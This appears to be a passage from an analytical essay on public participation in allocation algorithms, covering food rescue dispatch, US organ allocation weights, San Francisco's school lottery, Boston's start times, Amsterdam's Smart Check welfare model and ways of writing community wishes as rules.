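Lee and colleagues described a field trial as their next step. In his 2026 lecture, Procaccia still presented results only from past donations. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue now use a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits, provided by the platform Food Rescue Hero. According to the platform's July 2024 article *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, the tool grew out of a partnership with Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of the 2019 study, and her colleague Jonathan Lynn. The tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves the others up the list if they are close to the donor or have not received food for a while. The article describes no personal models, votes or group weights.

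Distance and time since the last donation are also the two factors that staff weighted most heavily in 2019. Poverty, income and access to food, which the disappointed volunteer cared about, are missing. Food Rescue Hero wanted to include food insecurity, but the areas it serves do not measure it consistently. Gaps in the data therefore led to roughly the ranking that staff alone might have chosen.

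Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that the number of donations to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest has doubled since the launch. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because some of the sites with the lowest numbers were just having a bad spell. The dispatchers still make the final choice. They may know, for instance, that a shelter is full because of the rain.

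### One score for each patient

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) went further, and patients have received lungs under weights that stakeholders helped to set. OPTN writes the rules for allocating organs in the United States, under a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). The older rules sort patients into classes, so two patients with nearly the same needs can have very different chances of receiving an organ if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary. In December 2018 OPTN's board approved replacing these rules with continuous distribution for all organs. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* lists what earns points: medical urgency, expected survival after the transplant, biological traits that make a match harder to find, patient access, and placement efficiency, which covers how easily the organ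 can reach the patient.

Each attribute has a rating scale that turns a patient's situation into a rating between 0 and 1, and the patient's score is the weighted sum of these ratings. Because distance depends on where the donor is, each patient gets a new score for every organ. The patient with the highest score is offered the organ first.

The network first derived weights for lung allocation with the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s. Respondents compare attributes in pairs and rate how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose a surgeon considers urgency twice as important as survival and six times as important as efficiency, and survival three times as important as efficiency. Her answers are consistent, since 2 × 3 = 6, and they give weights in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, or 0.6 for urgency, 0.3 for survival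 and 0.1 for efficiency.

If she instead says that survival is five times as important as efficiency, no set of weights fits all three answers, so the method has to find a compromise. With three attributes, it can multiply the numbers in each row of the table below, take the cube root of each product, and divide each root by the sum of the three roots.

| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Cube root of product | Weight |
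|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 0.58 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 1.36 | 0.34 |
| Efficiency | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Saaty also proposed a consistency ratio, which is 0 for perfectly consistent answers. By convention, respondents should reconsider their answers if the ratio is above 0.10. The surgeon's ratio is about 0.03, so the answers would pass.

Suppose two patients are scored with the first set of weights. Patient X is very ill and far away, with ratings of 0.9 for urgency, 0.4 for survival and 0.2 for efficiency. Patient Y is less ill, closer, and likely to live longer with the organ, with ratings of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 in the same order. X scores 0.54 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.68 and Y scores 0.30 + 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.65, so X gets the first offer.

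Anagnostides and colleagues report that transplant surgeons, patients, donor families and administrators have all taken part in the official exercises. They criticise the questions for holding everything else equal when attributes such as urgency and survival often move together. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from three for three attributes to 45 for ten. Each surgeon's weights depend on the scales she imagines for the attributes, because the questions don't specify them.

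The survey answers guide but do not bind the committees that write the rules. The committees also choose the attributes and the rating scales. For kidneys, they had extreme policies simulated first and then more moderate ones, as OPTN's *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution* describes. The simulations catch some bad consequences that no respondent could foresee, but they also give the committees a lot of room to depart from the survey.

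### Five percentage points for lungs

Lung allocation moved to the new score in 2023. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early national and multicentre analyses found higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list. These results are encouraging, though any other changes in lung transplantation around that time could have contributed.

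The regional organisations that recover organs may depart from the official ranking when an organ might otherwise go to waste. Across all organs, about 19% of allocations in 2023 were out of sequence, so the ranking did not decide who received those organs. Anagnostides and colleagues cite findings that these allocations favoured more affluent patients.

HRSA's preliminary analyses in October 2025 linked a rise in out-of-sequence lung allocation to the new score, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. The link is plausible because, if the score ranks distant patients highly, the organisation placing the lungs may have to contact many transplant centres while they deteriorate. But out-of-sequence allocation of kidneys also rose, from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023, while kidneys were still allocated under the old rules. Anagnostides and colleagues attribute the general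 rise to federal monitoring of wasted organs, which began in 2021 and gave the organisations a reason to place organs quickly.

The board asked its lung committee for changes. Placement efficiency counted for only 10% of the score, and the committee modelled larger weights. In the modelling, deaths on the waiting list rose when the weight exceeded 15%. A weight of 15%, combined with a new rating scale for distance, reduced how far lungs travelled and removed most of the harm to children and to patients with blood type O, but short patients were still at risk. Although all its members were uncomfortable with changing anything, the committee voted 9–0, with three abstentions, that 15% was the most responsible choice if the board insisted on acting. The board voted to act, by 30 votes to 2, on 20 November 2025 (OPTN board minutes, 2025).

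The extra five points came from the other attributes in proportion to their weights, so an attribute that had counted for 18% of the score now counts for 17%. Even a change this small can reverse a close call. In the example, the weights become 0.567 for urgency, 0.283 for survival and 0.15 for efficiency. Patient X drops to 0.653 and patient Y rises to 0.658, so Y gets the first offer.

By the time of the vote, out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had fallen almost to its earlier level. Some board members worried that the improvement would last only while the organisations knew HRSA was watching, which is a fair reason not to rely on it. Across all organs, the rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. The new lung weights cannot have caused that fall, because they took effect only in May 2026.

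The board had used an emergency procedure that lets it act first and take public comment afterwards. The rule expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. The rule took six months to come into force, so there was probably time to ask patients first. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation objected to the evidence and the process, and ISHLT (2026) records its position as "strongly oppose". The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, joined the campaign with 17 other organisations and warned that the change would hurt patients with blood type O and those whose immune systems reject most donors. The foundation also said that placement efficiency was a new category and that the committee was unanimously opposed, but the minutes show that the category already existed and that the committee's position was more qualified.

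According to OPTN (2026), a board member was still asking in June 2026 for out-of-sequence figures by organ, which would help to judge the change, and the network was still developing that kind of report. Separately, eight board members who represented patients and donors have resigned, which the American Society of Transplantation (AST) called a serious concern for the inclusiveness of the reforms. Patients can have a large share in the original survey and still have little influence when a board revises the weights.

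### Kidneys and hearts

Work on kidneys and the pancreas began in summer 2020. The committees chose their attributes and received two rounds of simulations, but the new rule has not taken effect. The heart committee had chosen attributes and started on rating scales when it published a concept paper, OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts*. In an August 2025 memo, HRSA (2025) asked for a plan to monitor and prevent out-of-sequence allocation before the score was adopted for another organ, such as the heart.

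HRSA then had the network pause all new policy work on continuous distribution to deal with out-of-sequence allocation first, according to HRSA's *Modernization in Action*. The pause appears to still be in place in late 2026. Kidneys therefore remain under the older rules, and hearts under the six tiers of urgency. Those tiers reward certain treatments, as the rise in balloon pumps showed, so the delay prolongs a system that doctors have learned to work around.

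### Answering in one's own interest

Anagnostides and colleagues argue that people may answer these surveys in their own interest. A small rural transplant centre benefits if organs travel further, while an urban one benefits if they stay close. A patient might overstate the importance of whichever attribute would raise her own score. People can also influence the list of attributes, for example when a centre argues for judging success after one year because its five-year results are worse.

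Anagnostides and colleagues cite behaviour outside the surveys as evidence that centres and patients respond to incentives. Centres accept slightly more hearts in May, just after a reporting window for their performance closes, perhaps because they have put off risky operations. About 2% of heart patients register at more than one centre, which requires money for travel and repeated evaluations. These patients receive transplants more often than others. None of this proves that anyone gave an insincere answer about weights. Insincerity would be very hard to prove, because a city surgeon may honestly believe that hearts should not travel far.

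A tentative 2025 survey produced a weight of 13.9% for people who had previously been living donors. Someone who once donated a kidney and now needs a heart would get these points. Anagnostides and colleagues think the weight should apparently be zero for a fixed group of patients, since a past donation does not make anyone sicker or more likely to survive. But they also see a reason for a positive weight, because it rewards living donation and could increase the supply of other organs.

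Self-interest is a poor explanation for this weight, because few respondents can have been living donors who would gain from it. Gratitude seems more likely. Many people would consider it unfair to let someone who had donated an organ die waiting for one, whatever the effect on future donations. The survey format may also have contributed. If a survey has seven attributes, a respondent who considers them all equally important gives each one 14.3%, so a weight near 14% could partly reflect respondents with no strong opinion.

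A weight this large would still matter a great deal to the few patients it helps. In the lung example, three points separated patient X from patient Y. A bonus of 13.9 points would put almost any former donor ahead of both. A community might want this, but respondents who compared attributes in the abstract may not have realised they were asking for it.

Lee and colleagues thought manipulation was virtually impossible in their food system because each model takes part in many unpredictable decisions. This seems too optimistic, because a pantry's size and neighbourhood rarely change. A pantry in a poor area that exaggerates the importance of poverty will therefore gain a little from almost every donation, although the pantry has only three votes in a hundred, which limits the damage.

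A larger survey dilutes the effect of one person exaggerating, but not of many people exaggerating in the same direction. Suppose 100 people each give placement efficiency a weight of 10%. If ten of them work at centres that would benefit and answer 50% instead, the average rises by four percentage points to 14%, an increase nearly as large as the change that caused the dispute over lungs. Publishing each group's average would let others see this. Giving each group a fixed share of the vote, as the food charity did, would also stop a centre from gaining influence by having more staff fill in the survey.

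Some self-interested answers should count. Patients with blood type O can receive organs only from type O donors, so they have a reason to want points for being hard to match. They also know best what the extra waiting does to them. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave the decision to people like the academics who completed the heart survey, who had less to gain but also less direct experience. An agency could ask both groups and look closely at the attributes on which they differ most.

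Anagnostides and colleagues prefer to design the survey so that respondents gain less by exaggerating, and to ask about results instead of patients' attributes. Questions about results make it harder for a patient to see which answer would help her, but a rural centre can still tell that it would gain if respondents cared less about distance. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits what any design can achieve. Critics add that even a survey in which honest answers serve respondents best will fail if respondents do not understand this and try to outwit it anyway. Anagnostides and colleagues reply that, after extensive testing, hospitals came to trust kidney exchange software whose workings clinicians could not follow.

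A housing agency would face the same problem with its providers. An organisation that runs rapid rehousing has a reason to say that moving many people out of homelessness matters more than housing the most vulnerable, and it may well believe this. The agency could ask former clients of several programmes the same questions. If their answers differed greatly from the provider's, the agency could ask both to explain their answers before it sets any weights.

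## Deployed systems that met objections

A survey can reveal disagreement before an agency builds anything. Officials in San Francisco, Boston and Amsterdam faced serious opposition after they had built a system, although each city had consulted the public at some stage.

### San Francisco's school lottery

Since 2011, San Francisco families have ranked their preferred public elementary schools from anywhere in the city, and software has assigned the places. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) lists the three main goals of the district's policy: to reverse racial isolation, give children fair access to opportunities, and make the process transparent.

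When a school has too few places, siblings of current pupils come first. Children from the areas with the lowest test scores have a priority called CTIP1, and children who live nearby also get some priority. A random draw breaks the remaining ties, so parents call the whole system "the lottery".

The software uses a version of the top trading cycles algorithm. In each round, it links every child to the school they most want among those with places left, and every school to the child with the highest priority there. Suppose schools X and Y have one place each. Ana has the highest priority at X but wants Y, and Ben has the highest priority at Y but wants X. The links form a circle, so the software gives both children the school they want. Cara, who also wanted Y, has to try her next choice. She could not have got Y by ranking the schools differently, because her list cannot break the circle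 between Ana and Ben. Economists call a method strategy-proof when no family can gain by misreporting its preferences.

This only helps families who know and believe it. None of the 13 parents whom Robertson and colleagues interviewed felt that they clearly understood the algorithm, and one said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know." Another had heard from some parents that she should list as many schools as possible, and from others that she should list only two. Listing only two is bad advice, because a short list does not improve a child's chances at the schools on it and leaves no other options if the child gets into none of them.

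The team also analysed the kindergarten applications of 4,594 children in 2017.

| | Children with CTIP1 priority | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Average number of schools ranked | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Third graders meeting the English standard at the school where they enrolled | 45.0% | 57.2% |

Nearly every child who had the priority got their first choice, as intended. But the designers had assumed that these families would use it to get into the most sought-after schools, and on average they enrolled in schools with lower test scores. Transport may be part of the reason. One parent, who had no car and a child with special needs, could not manage a school three blocks uphill. An advisory council of African American parents had also warned that Black pupils face racism in racially diverse classrooms, which is a reason to avoid some schools with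 higher scores.

Test scores also reflect pupils' circumstances at home, so the gap in scores does not prove that CTIP1 children got worse teaching. Families without priority listed more schools, which Robertson and colleagues suggest may be a sign of strategic behaviour. It is at least as likely that these families needed more fallbacks. The interviews provide little evidence about the families the priority was meant to help, because in all 12 households that answered a questionnaire, a parent had a bachelor's degree, and none of the 12 respondents identified as Black.

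The more basic problem was that schools can end up segregated when families get their first choices. In 2018 the school board found that segregation had increased since the lottery began. Other changes in the city could have contributed, but many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them, which is hard to explain without family choice.

### Eight years of replacement plans

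In 2018, the board voted unanimously to start developing a replacement for the lottery but left it in place, according to the San Francisco Unified School District's announcement (SFUSD, 2018). The resolution promised extensive outreach to families. News reports often said incorrectly that the board had abolished the lottery.

SFUSD's outreach over two years included 11 committee meetings, 12 community workshops and dozens of other conversations, according to *SF Board of Education Approves New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Students* (2020). In December 2020 the board approved a new plan by 6 votes to 1. Families would choose among the schools in their own zone, and the assignment rules would make each school reflect the diversity of its zone. The board left the zone boundaries, the algorithm and the diversity categories for later, so families had commented on the plan without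 knowing which schools it would offer them.

The zones never came into use. The district had hoped to start in 2022–23 at the earliest. It moved the date to 2025–26 because the maps were complex to draw, according to SFUSD's *Implementation Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Schools is Extended* (2022). Within months it added another year, partly to allow more time with families, according to SFUSD's *Extending Student Assignment Policy Timeline by One Year to 2026-27* (2022). SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) announced that the zones would not start in 2026–27 either, because of "district circumstances". The superintendent cited the expansion of transitional kindergarten, the year before kindergarten, but The Frisc's *SFUSD replacement for stressful school lottery delayed again* points to a district document that does not support this explanation.

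By autumn 2026 the district had dropped zones and was considering two kinds of neighbourhood assignment, both described in Maxwell's (2026) *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System*. Option B would guarantee a place at the neighbourhood school to families who applied on time, and let them apply to any other school in the city. Option C would guarantee the place even to late applicants, but they could apply elsewhere only for citywide programmes, such as language immersion and schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade.

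The district surveyed families online about these options. It told them that the board had not yet chosen a plan and that their answers would help the board give direction, according to the introduction to SFUSD's *School Reorganization* (2026). Of nearly 3,000 respondents, 72% said option B would meet their needs and 48% said the same of option C. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the board chose C by 5 votes to 2 on 13 October.

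The two percentages add up to 120, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents found both plans acceptable. At least 24% would have accepted B but not C. The vote therefore went against the more popular plan, although many respondents also found C acceptable.

Both sides appealed to fairness. Board members who backed C argued that citywide choice rewards families with the time to study dozens of schools, and takes pupils and money from schools in poorer neighbourhoods. Parents at the meeting replied that lower-income families in the south-east of the city would lose the chance to avoid those same schools. Each side could be right about a different period. If the promised investment improves the neighbourhood schools, later children may gain, but children who start before then will have less chance to avoid schools that have not yet improved.

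The vote set only a direction. The board will take its final vote on 13 April 2027, and the new system will start in 2028–29 (SFUSD, 2026). The lottery continues until then. The district is holding workshops on the details, with childcare and interpretation (SFUSD, *Neighborhood Schools Community Workshop Registration*). Boehm (2026) reports in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* that many families doubt the replacement will work. They have good reason to watch the details, because the attendance boundaries and tiebreakers will largely determine how segregated the schools are, and neither exists yet.

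### Boston's start times

Boston's dispute was over school start times, not admissions. Each bus serves several schools, so the schools have to start at different times, and many high schools started very early. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an algorithm that chose start times for all the schools together. The district wanted teenagers to start later because they need the sleep, young children to finish earlier, and bus costs to fall.

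In December 2017 the Boston School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved a policy based on these goals. The district published a schedule that met the goals. It would have changed most schools' hours, with some young children starting as early as 7:15 a.m. Parents who had arranged jobs and childcare around the existing hours protested in large numbers, and the superintendent withdrew the schedule before the end of the month.

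The district had asked families and staff which hours they preferred before it ran the algorithm. But a parent can sincerely want teenagers to start later and still object when she learns that her six-year-old will start at 7:15 to free up a bus. The district's earlier questions had not mentioned this trade-off. Parents had no formal power to stop the schedule, but they stopped it by protesting, which works best for people who are organised and have time. The teenagers who would have benefited continued to start early.

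### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam sometimes investigates whether applicants for social assistance qualify, and it built a model called Smart Check to help staff decide whom to investigate. The model used 15 pieces of data, on matters such as income, assets, housing and earlier benefits, according to the Algorithm Register's entry for *Researchworthiness*. An employee checked each flagged application before any investigation, and a different employee decided on the benefit.

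Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare and work. At the end of 2021 the developers explained the model's purpose, data, effect on staff and bias analysis to the council. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as a sign of possible fraud, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregular applications. It also objected that the city used algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

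The developers removed variables that might discriminate and took more care to justify the use of personal data, but they did not stop. A pilot on live applications began in April 2023, thirteen months after the advice, and ran until that summer.

Accounts of the results differ. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer applicants, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained versions of the model and data from the city. According to an article from their investigation on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, the city found the system "still not fair and effective". Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, according to a project summary on the same site.

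The two accounts of bias may be compatible, because a pilot of a few months can show a gap between women and men and still include too few cases to rule out chance. The accounts of effectiveness are harder to reconcile. An agency that wants to use such a pilot as evidence should publish its criteria for success in advance.

In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher whom the city had asked to follow the project, recommended ending it. He argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. The responsible alderman, Groot Wassink, stopped development the same month because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. (Openresearch.amsterdam dates the presentation of the final evaluation to February 2023, before the pilot began,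 which must be a slip for 2024.)

Certainty is a demanding standard that the old method would not meet either. According to the register entry, which describes an analysis from before the end of the pilot, the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. If that was still true in the pilot, ending the project left applicants with the less equal method. De Zwart's second argument is stronger because it concerns whether the benefit was worth the risk. The Participation Council's privacy complaint also does not depend on the bias results, since it would apply to a perfectly unbiased model.

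The Participation Council no longer existed by the time of the final vote. The city council had abolished it on 24 January 2024 because, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The advisers' position depended on the government they advised, although nothing in the decision links the abolition to Smart Check, and the alderman had already stopped the project.

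### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US federal housing department on citizen participation, proposed comparing such cases on a ladder of eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens have over the result.

- Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, aim to win people over or to treat them as the problem. Arnstein did not count either as participation.
- Informing, consultation and placation let people hear and be heard. Under placation, some citizens get seats as advisers, but officials keep the right to decide. She called these three rungs tokenism.
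- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control give people a share of the decision, most of it, or all of it.

| Case | Whom officials asked, and when | About what | Who could say no | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, zones | Families and community groups, before the 2020 vote | The outline of a new system | The school board | Consultation |
| San Francisco, neighbourhood schools | Families who answered a survey, before the 2026 vote | Whether each plan would meet their needs | The school board | Consultation |
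| Boston | Families and staff, before the schedule existed | Preferred hours | The School Committee and the superintendent | Consultation |
| Amsterdam | The Participation Council, before the pilot | The whole model | The alderman and the city council | Placation |

Parents who rank schools in the San Francisco lottery affect where their own child goes, but others set the rules. Ranking schools would not count as any level of participation in the design of the system.

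Arnstein wrote that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" (quoted in Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022, *Power to the People?*). Such participation also allows officials to claim that they considered every side while only some sides benefit.

The ladder is useful for describing participation but works poorly as a scoring system. It treats citizens as a single group facing officials, but citizens in San Francisco wanted different things from each other. If the families who answered the survey had controlled the decision, they would have been on the top rung, but families who never saw the survey would have gained no power.

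### Whether consultation gives officials cover

Mona Sloane and colleagues sharpen Arnstein's complaint in their critique of participation in machine learning, arguing that consultation can lend a system legitimacy without giving the people consulted any power over it. They warn of "participation-washing", a term Birhane and colleagues use for efforts that only look like participation, are badly carried out, or use participants' voices to reach a goal someone has already chosen.

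San Francisco offers some support for this. The district justifies its new plan, option C, by saying that families found the lottery complicated and unpredictable. They did, but option B would have addressed much of that complaint, since it also guaranteed a neighbourhood place to anyone who applied on time. C differs from B mainly in limiting choice, and families had favoured the plan without that limit. The complaint therefore doesn't fully justify choosing C over B.

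But the same survey gave opponents their best evidence. KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026) reports that the decision went against broad parent support, which the board's critics would have had a harder time showing without a survey. It is harder for officials to defend a decision by pointing to a consultation when the results are public and the question is specific enough for anyone to see whether the decision matches the answers.

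Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that some objections are lost when officials write them down. The title adapts the four functions of the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework, which are govern, map, measure and manage. Pandey and Saxena say agencies recognise public input only in forms they can administer, such as attendance counts, coded comments and compliance records. An agency can record a request to remove year of birth from a model and mark it as done. But a framework for managing a system's risks has no obvious place for a demand not to build the system, or for a person's account of what years of official suspicion have done to them. They call this the legibility trap and argue that it would survive even a legal duty to consult, because an agency would have to document that it had complied.

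Pandey and Saxena apply the idea to 22 documents about three American systems: a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit, and rules on police surveillance technology in Oakland. In their analysis, the problem in Allegheny County began with procurement and design, before any engagement with the community. Detroit's process was fully documented but changed nothing. Tawana Petty, who had organised against facial recognition there for years, described herself as "beyond exhausted". They count this exhaustion as a harm separate from any the system causes.

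The Amsterdam case fits half of the argument. The developers acted on the advice they could turn into changes to the model, and went ahead despite the advice to stop. But the city's own account plainly records the advice to stop. The Participation Council lacked the authority to make the city act on it. San Francisco's survey result was also preserved in full but was outvoted, so better records would not have helped much in either city.

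The theory is also difficult to test. Pandey and Saxena found that Oakland, which has one of the strongest laws of this kind, partly escaped the trap. They treat this as clarifying their argument, not as evidence against it. If cases where participation fails and cases where it partly succeeds both support the theory, the theory needs a more precise statement of what result would count against it.

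Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, where trade unions could back workers' views on new technology with a negotiated agreement. The unions did not depend on the employer for their existence. A client panel with its own funding and a legal right to delay a new model would be in a similar position and much harder to ignore than Amsterdam's council was.

### Why these cases became famous

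People are more likely to hear about a new school schedule when thousands of parents protest than when a district changes its hours after routine meetings and has no trouble. Researchers and journalists also choose cases that make a good story, and Pandey and Saxena deliberately picked theirs to show different forms of one problem. So we cannot tell from these cases how often matching systems meet opposition, or whether most consultations are empty.

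Some failing systems draw no more protest than successful ones, because people on a waiting list rarely have the means to organise as Boston's parents did. A lack of protest is therefore weak evidence that the public agrees with a system's goals.

It is also hard to know what better consultation would have changed. Boston's parents might have accepted a schedule that moved fewer schools, or they might have fought any schedule that moved theirs. To find out, someone would need to follow many agencies, including those that consult nobody, from the day they propose a system, and record which systems survive and how the people affected fare. A register of public algorithms like Amsterdam's would be a good starting point because it lists systems whether or not anyone has complained.

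### What agencies can say in reply

An agency can answer that the law gives it the decision. If San Francisco's elected school board had to adopt whatever most survey respondents preferred, a few thousand unelected people would be making the policy. Birhane and colleagues, who are sympathetic to participation, also worry that it could replace legitimate democratic government. Amsterdam has to check that applicants qualify for benefits, so the Participation Council could ask it to drop the model but not the checks. The law also limits what a community may choose, for example in how a system uses race.

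Even with a democratic mandate, a public body should explain how it will use the views it asks for. Families who filled in the San Francisco survey knew that the board would decide, but not what would lead it to choose the less popular plan. The board could have said beforehand that it would put stable enrolment ahead of choice, and asked families which version of that policy they could accept.

Lack of time can be a good reason to limit consultation, because delay keeps the old system in place. San Francisco began to replace its school lottery in 2018 and will finish in 2028 if there are no further delays. The district wanted more time to consult families, partly for their benefit, but each delay prolonged a system that the board had already judged a failure. Maxwell also attributes the delays to the pandemic, administrative problems and budget deficits.

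Proper consultation also costs money, which a district with a deficit has to take from something else. But skipping it can cost more. Amsterdam spent three years developing a model that it used for a few months. More than a year before the pilot, the city's advisers had told it to stop. Even if it disagreed, it could have decided then how much evidence of fairness it would require, and worked out whether a short pilot could provide it.

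The most serious reply is that the people who take part do not represent everyone else. The San Francisco survey was open to anyone who chose to answer. The new rule will apply to children who were about three when the board voted, and many of their parents had not yet dealt with the district. The current families who could most easily respond will keep their places. Citywide choice also favours parents with time to research schools, who are probably the most likely to fill in a survey about it. For these reasons, the board could reasonably give the 72% figure less weight.

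However, an agency can use this reply against any result it dislikes. Some of the strongest objections to option C came from parents in poorer neighbourhoods, whom the board said the plan would help. Maxwell reports that Coleman Advocates, a group that campaigns for the city's children, asked for town halls in addition to the survey, to learn what families needed. If a district suspects that its respondents are unrepresentative, it can publish the answers by neighbourhood and income, then ask families in the groups that are missing from them. If the board had done this before October, it would have known whether the families it meant to protect from the lottery wanted that protection.

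## Turning one community's principles into a specification

San Francisco's school board has chosen the principle of a guaranteed place near home, but not yet the detailed rules that will put it into effect. A principle affects the clients of any matching system only through rules that software and staff can follow, and the written rules may not do what people asked for.

### Eight ways to write down a wish

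The wishes in this table resemble ones that people expressed in Los Angeles and Allegheny County. The rules are invented, except the one for people with thin records, which follows Allegheny County's.

| Form | Wish | Rule | What the rule loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in the objective | Find people homes they will keep | Maximise the number who do not return to a shelter within two years | Whether they are safe and content there |
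| Hard constraint | Leave no group behind | Exit rates may differ by at most 10 points between groups | Any concern about a gap of 9 points |
| Reserved share | Help people before the street harms them | 20% of units go to people homeless for less than six months | The claim of someone homeless for seven months |
| Excluded data field | Do not hold my race or neighbourhood against me | Remove race and zip code from the model | Protection from fields that reveal the same thing, such as which shelter a person uses |
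| Second route | Do not overlook people who avoid hospitals | A questionnaire replaces the score for anyone with less than 90 days of records | People whose records are long but nearly empty |
| Human override | Let a person decide | A caseworker may change any match and must give a written reason | The time and confidence to disagree |
| Disclosure rule | Tell me where I stand | Clients can look up their place in the queue | How long they will wait, and why others are ahead |
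| Decision not to build | Provide homes instead of ranking people | The agency drops the model | The homes, since dropping a model does not pay for any |

Some wishes can be written in more than one form, and the choice can change who gets a home. In the earlier example, two groups of 100 people share 100 units, and group 2 starts out worse off and gains slightly more from a unit. An agency that wants more exits and a smaller gap between the groups could put both in the objective and set how many exits one point of the gap is worth. At 0.10 exits per point, the best split gives group 1 no units, while at 0.12 it gives 22 units to group 1 and 78 to group 2, which closes the gap almost completely. Except at an exact tie, no weight produces a split in between, so a community that wants a compromise has to write it as a constraint. The change would be more gradual if people differed more within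 each group.

An agency that removes race from a model should still record it, or nobody will be able to check how each racial group fares. Agencies should also write down their reasons for deciding not to build a model. Otherwise, new managers can propose the same model without answering the objections to it.

### Safeguards that exist on paper

Overrides, complaints routes and disclosure rules work only if people have the time and information to use them. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, looked for weak points in the safeguards around Avola, a tool that an unnamed Dutch city uses for welfare benefits. Avola uses coded legal rules to recommend whether an applicant qualifies, and a caseworker decides.

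The team worked with eight people: four municipal employees, two members of the ombudsman's staff, who mediate between residents and the city, and two people from civil society organisations. In three-hour workshops, six of the eight added to a large printed map of the people, software and institutions around Avola. The team had drafted the map mainly from the city's public register of algorithms. It then merged the six versions and applied a method from aviation and energy safety. In this method, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw who controls whom and who reports back to whom, and work out which missing or mistaken action could lead to each loss.

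Suppose Avola uses out-of-date records and wrongly recommends refusing an applicant. The caseworker can overrule the recommendation but may trust Avola too much, and may have to justify any disagreement to quality-control staff. If the applicant complains, the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city did not track error rates, so it might never notice that other applicants had the same problem.

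Outsiders would also struggle to notice it. The register recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but it left out the findings. The researchers obtained the rights assessment, where the response to a question about error rates was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". One of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

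The team predicted these failures by reasoning, not observation, and found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. No caseworkers or benefit applicants took part. But the exercise takes few resources, and a housing agency could run it with both groups before launching a system. This would probably produce more exact rules, such as paid time for caseworkers to question a match, a different person to handle complaints, and a yearly count of overrides and complaints to reveal patterns.

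### A vote on equal shares and equal outcomes

Suppose a panel of nine officials, providers, and current and former clients has to divide the 100 units in the example. Some want equal shares, others want equal exit rates, and nobody wants to leave group 1 with nothing. As Gupta and colleagues advise, the panel looks at what is feasible before it chooses a rule. The last column of its menu shows what the gap would be if a unit raised group 2's exit rate by only 39 points instead of the predicted 50.

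| Units (group 1 / group 2) | Exits, group 1 | Exits, group 2 | Total exits | Gap in points | Gap if units help group 2 less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 70 | 45 | 115 | 25 | 30.5 |
| 40 / 60 | 66 | 50 | 116 | 16 | 22.6 |
| 33 / 67 | 63.2 | 53.5 | 116.7 | 9.7 | 17.1 |
| 22 / 78 | 58.8 | 59 | 117.8 | 0.2 | 8.4 |

Whoever draws up the menu could steer the vote by leaving something out, so members should be able to add splits of their own.

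Each member then writes down the largest gap they would accept. Four write 0, one writes 10, one writes 15 and three write 25. The panel adopts the middle answer, 10. If the three members who wrote 25 had exaggerated and written 50, the average would have risen from about 11 to 19, but the middle answer would still be 10.

The panel wants shares as equal as possible within a 10-point gap, which means a 33/67 split. If someone writes the rule as "maximise exits within a 10-point gap", the software will select a 12/88 split instead. That split produces 118.8 exits and puts group 2 ahead by 9 points, so it satisfies the written rule but isn't what the panel asked for. Running the draft rule and showing the panel the result would catch the mistake.

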